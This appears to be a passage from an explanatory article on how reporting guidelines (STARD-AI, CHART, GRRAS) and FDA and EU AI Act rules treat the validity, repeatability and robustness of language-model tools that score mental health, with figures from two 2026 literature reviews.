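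*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers validity thoroughly. Researchers have to describe the reference standard and why they chose it, say whether they set the cut-offs in advance, and tabulate the test's results against the reference. They also have to state whether the people who judged the reference standard had seen the test's results. Item 31 is "Estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision (such as 95% confidence intervals)".

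Engineers often use "precision" for agreement between repeated measurements, but in STARD-AI it means the width of a confidence interval. The interval around the invented tool's sensitivity indicates how much that figure might differ in another sample of patients. It does not measure how many patients would change category on a second run.

Item 21 covers "any analyses of variability in diagnostic accuracy", and a team could report repeated runs there. But the word "any" makes this optional, and accuracy can stay constant while individual patients' results change. The completed checklist for *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of software that detects AI-written text, marks 14 items as new in STARD-AI, and none of them concerns repeated runs. The researchers put their test-retest interval under item 27, which is meant for the time between the test and the reference standard.

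The first version of STARD, published in 2003, had two items on test reproducibility, both qualified with "if done", but the 2015 revision has no separate item on it. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes how an 85-member group made that revision. Eight specialists in laboratory medicine tried out a draft. Three of them warned that it might not cover important matters such as test reproducibility, and suggested separate extensions for laboratory tests. The changes after this trial were mostly to the wording, and the final list still had no reproducibility item. STARD-AI, which built on that list ten years later, has no separate item either.

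There is a reasonable case for leaving repeatability out of an accuracy paper on a blood test, because the manufacturer normally measures it before anyone studies accuracy, and the paper can cite that work. But a language model with a newly written prompt has no such record, and the accuracy study may be the only study ever done on it.

A checklist also doesn't ensure that researchers do the work. The team that filled in the copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* quoted above, for a study of acoustic data, left the entries for sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias blank. Korevaar and colleagues reported that the original STARD had improved reporting only modestly, although more than 200 journals had adopted it. They concluded that authors and reviewers also need practical tools such as templates.

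### CHART and GRRAS

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo and colleagues (2025) developed its 12 items with the help of 531 people, and six journals published it simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines. *CHART Checklist* includes an item for the name and version of each model. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice for parents about vitamin D, CHART also emphasises how researchers developed their prompts and asked their questions, what reference standard they used, whether they archived the answers, and which answers were potentially harmful.

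An archive is valuable because another team can ask a later version the same questions and compare the answers. But if the researchers asked each question only once, the archive has no data on repeatability.

The 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) cover the subject that STARD dropped. Their 15 items include the number of raters, patients and repeated measurements, the time between measurements, whether the ratings were independent, and estimates of reliability and agreement with their statistical uncertainty. The guidelines were written for human raters and measuring instruments, but they suit language models well because each run is a repeated measurement and each prompt or model can count as a rater.

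The table lists what each guideline contains on the three criteria.

| Guideline | Validity | Repeatability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Performance on measures set in advance | "Consistency of outputs", with no number of runs or statistic | No item; a plan for poor input |
| STARD-AI | Detailed items on the reference standard, cut-offs and accuracy | No item; optional under variability in accuracy | No item; optional under variability in accuracy |
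| CHART | Reference standard | Query strategy and archived answers | Prompt development |
| GRRAS | No item | Detailed items on repeated ratings and their agreement | No item |

A clinic that followed STARD-AI for the accuracy part of its study and GRRAS for the repeated runs would have found the invented tool's fault. But neither checklist would have led the clinic to add irrelevant details to a transcript, or to check that the score rose when Ruth said she had stopped enjoying anything.

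### What researchers have reported so far

Two reviews from August 2026 describe what researchers reported before these guidelines could have had much effect. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) examined 201 papers published from 2019 to 2024. All of them predate TRIPOD-LLM, so the review's figures are a baseline, not a measure of compliance.

Of the 201 papers, 187 (93%) reported standard measures of classification accuracy, such as sensitivity, but the criteria they measured accuracy against were much weaker. Only 64 papers (31.8%) mentioned a standard psychiatric questionnaire or classification, and only 17 (8.5%) specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels. Two-thirds of the papers used posts from social media and online forums.

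One popular data set labels 137 Reddit users as depressed because they wrote that they had a diagnosis, and includes 755 others for comparison. A program that called nobody depressed would match the labels of about 85% of these users. A model that did better might still lack validity as a test for depression, because it might have learned to recognise people who discuss their diagnosis online rather than people who have depression.

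Bleuze and colleagues also doubt that clinicians would accept self-completed questionnaires as a basis for diagnostic labels. This objection is fair for a tool that claims to diagnose depression, but too harsh for one that only estimates a questionnaire score, like the tool in Ruth's clinic.

The review found no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting in any of the 201 papers, and to the reviewers' knowledge no clinic was using any of the systems in routine mental health care. It does not report how many papers repeated their runs. Repeating runs matters less for many of these papers than it would for a chatbot, because 124 used BERT, an older kind of model that typically turns a text into numbers for a classifier. Once trained, such a system does not draw its answer at random. Repeatability matters more for the papers that used GPT models, ten of which did not disclose the version.

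The second review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers 71 studies in which people judged the "reliability" of a model's answers. In these studies, the word had a much looser meaning than in psychometrics and covered six qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. A study can therefore report high reliability after checking only that the answers were factually correct, which is a question of validity.

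Only 8 of the 71 studies (11%) tested what a psychologist would call reliability, which is whether a model gave stable answers to the same question. Two of these were among the 26 clinical studies and six were among the 45 public health studies. Robustness is not one of the six qualities. Twenty-two of the studies used only one or two human evaluators.

The 11% doesn't necessarily hold for all medical research on language models, because the reviewers excluded studies without human evaluators, and researchers who repeat a prompt many times often let software compare the answers, as Franc's team did. The figure does show that a reader can't tell from the word "reliability" in a title whether the researchers ran the model more than once.

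Yang, Ko and Woo conclude that a single universal standard could hardly assess reliability adequately, because clinical and public health uses differ. The acceptable amount of error does depend on the use, since a changed answer is more dangerous in emergency triage than in a leaflet about vitamins. But both uses can share the same definition of repeatability and the same instruction to report it.

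### The US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The agency's guidance separates the criteria better than most reporting guidelines do. The draft from which Shyr and colleagues took their definitions distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility, and both from accuracy. In January 2025 the agency also published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices, including evidence of performance in relevant patient subgroups.

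FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and the definitions set no general limit for an acceptable result. A company would have to argue that its own limit suits the intended use.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, discussed generative AI in mental health devices. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provided therapy to adults with depression, and then riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription.

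The discussion centred on treatment, so it applies only partly to tools that produce a score. But treatment and assessment are hard to separate in practice. A therapy chatbot has to judge whether a patient is getting worse or is at risk of suicide, and that judgement is an assessment even if the patient never sees a score. The chatbot's judgements therefore need to be tested for validity, reliability and robustness, just as a separate screening tool's would be.

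### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of these documents, only the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a separate legal requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

Robustness has a broader meaning in the Act than in most of the studies described here. It covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when people use it. A transcription program dropping the word "not" would seem to count as such an error. A patient describing the same symptoms in different words might count as an inconsistency, though the Act does not mention rewording.

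The EU AI Act does not clearly require repeatability. Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, which appears to mean that accuracy and robustness should not decline over time. A triage model with steady overall accuracy would meet that description even if many patients' answers changed from run to run. A regulator could perhaps treat such changes as "inconsistencies" within the system, but the Act has no separate requirement for agreement between runs and sets no numerical limit for validity, reliability or robustness.

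These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The August 2028 date covers most clinical scoring tools, because it applies to medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, and EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The December 2027 date may apply to some triage tools, because the Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

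### General-purpose chatbots

Both systems of regulation depend heavily on what the maker intends a product to do. Suppose Ruth's nurse pastes the transcript into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a PHQ-9 score. The chatbot returns 14, as a purpose-built tool might, and the score could affect Ruth's care in the same way. But the company sells the chatbot for general use and has not claimed that it can measure depression, so the company would not normally have to show the FDA how accurate or repeatable such scores are. The FDA also does not regulate how an individual clinician practises medicine.

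Consumer health products can be in a similar position. At launch, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet people can ask it whether to go to hospital, and the Mount Sinai team tested it on that question. A disclaimer does not make the answer less important to someone having an asthma attack. But regulating every program that can answer a medical question as a device would mean regulating search engines and most chatbots too, and no regulator could test all the questions people might ask.

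The AI Act partly closes the gap for organisations. If a clinic changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, the clinic can take on the legal duties of a provider, including those in Article 15. A clinic that built a depression score from an ordinary chatbot might therefore have to do the testing that the chatbot's maker never did. It is less clear whether a nurse's occasional question would count as such a change.

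The Act's duties for organisations that use AI do not apply to private individuals. If Ruth asks the chatbot about her own mood at home, she has no duty to test it, and the company may not have tested it for that use either.
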